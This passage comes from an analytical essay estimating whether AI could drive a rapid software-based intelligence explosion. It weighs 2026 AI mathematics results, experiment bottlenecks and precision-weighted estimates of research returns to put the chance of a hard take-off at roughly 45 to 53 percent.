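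Mathematicians had already studied these problems. The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939, and several attempted proofs had turned out to contain mistakes. AI also seems to have done more than try huge numbers of possibilities. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

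These results count against the strong form of Thorstad's claim. Difficulty depends partly on who is looking, so an apparent shortage of discoveries may be a shortage of ones that people can reach. This fits well with Gwern's idea of a new curve: a new kind of mathematician would find many problems that are easy for it, even in a field where people had spent centuries making the discoveries that were easy for them.

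The 2026 results in AI mathematics are much weaker evidence that β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder, is small. Even if β is large, a sudden increase in research input will solve a backlog of old problems that smaller efforts had given up on. AI may also be making the discoveries that are easiest for it first. Estimating β for AI mathematics would require tracking how much computing it takes to solve problems of similar importance over several years, and the 2026 results are too recent for that.

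Solving a hard problem can also bring little practical benefit. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the first deterministic method that finds the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas. The problem had been open for decades, but a method from 2000 was already so close to the ideal that the new one will save almost no time in practice. Research on AI software may likewise solve hard problems but barely improve the models.

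Mathematics is also the field where thinking alone seems most likely to be enough. Yudkowsky contrasts it with particle physics and astronomy, where researchers wait years for accelerators and telescopes. He writes that thinking twice as fast would mostly make astronomers twice as frustrated about telescope time.

He argues that most fields are closer to mathematics than that, because most laboratories close at night, and they would keep their equipment running if it were the main limit. This proves less than he suggests. Laboratories also close because people do the manual work, and cell cultures and long chemical reactions continue unattended overnight. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designers are.

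*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that even fields that depend on experiments could make dramatic theoretical progress if they had far more thinkers. That seems right for fields with a lot of unexplained data, but less convincing where the data don't exist yet.

Ideas in AI research are harder to test than ideas in mathematics but easier to test than ideas in medicine. AI experiments run on computers, so they are much faster than clinical trials and need no patients. But a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, whereas the only sure way to learn whether an idea improves a very large model may be to train one. AI's success in mathematics therefore suggests that it will be good at coming up with ideas for AI research, but is weaker evidence that it can quickly find out which of them work.

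### The weight of the old slowdown

Direct data on AI software should count for more than the economic record, but they are still too imprecise to replace it. If there is a 90% chance that the true r for AI software lies within Eth and Davidson's range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, then the chance that r is above 1 is roughly 61%.

We can treat the economy's r of 0.3 as a second, much less reliable measurement of the same quantity. AI software differs greatly from the rest of the economy, so the 90% range around 0.3 should be wide. If we assume it extends a factor of ten in each direction, weighting each measurement by its precision lowers the central estimate from 1.2 to about 0.9, and the chance that r is above 1 falls to about 45%. If the range extends a factor of 30 instead, the chance is about 53%.

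The factors of ten and 30 are guesses, and someone who thinks research is much the same everywhere would choose smaller ones. The chance of a hard take-off is lower than these probabilities, because it would require r to be well above 1, AI to do nearly all the research, and a fixed stock of computers to be enough.

Most of the fall from 61% to 45% comes from the increase in research input rather than from the slowdown. Without the slowdown, the economy's r would have been about 0.36 instead of 0.3, and the same calculation would give a chance of about 47% instead of 45%.
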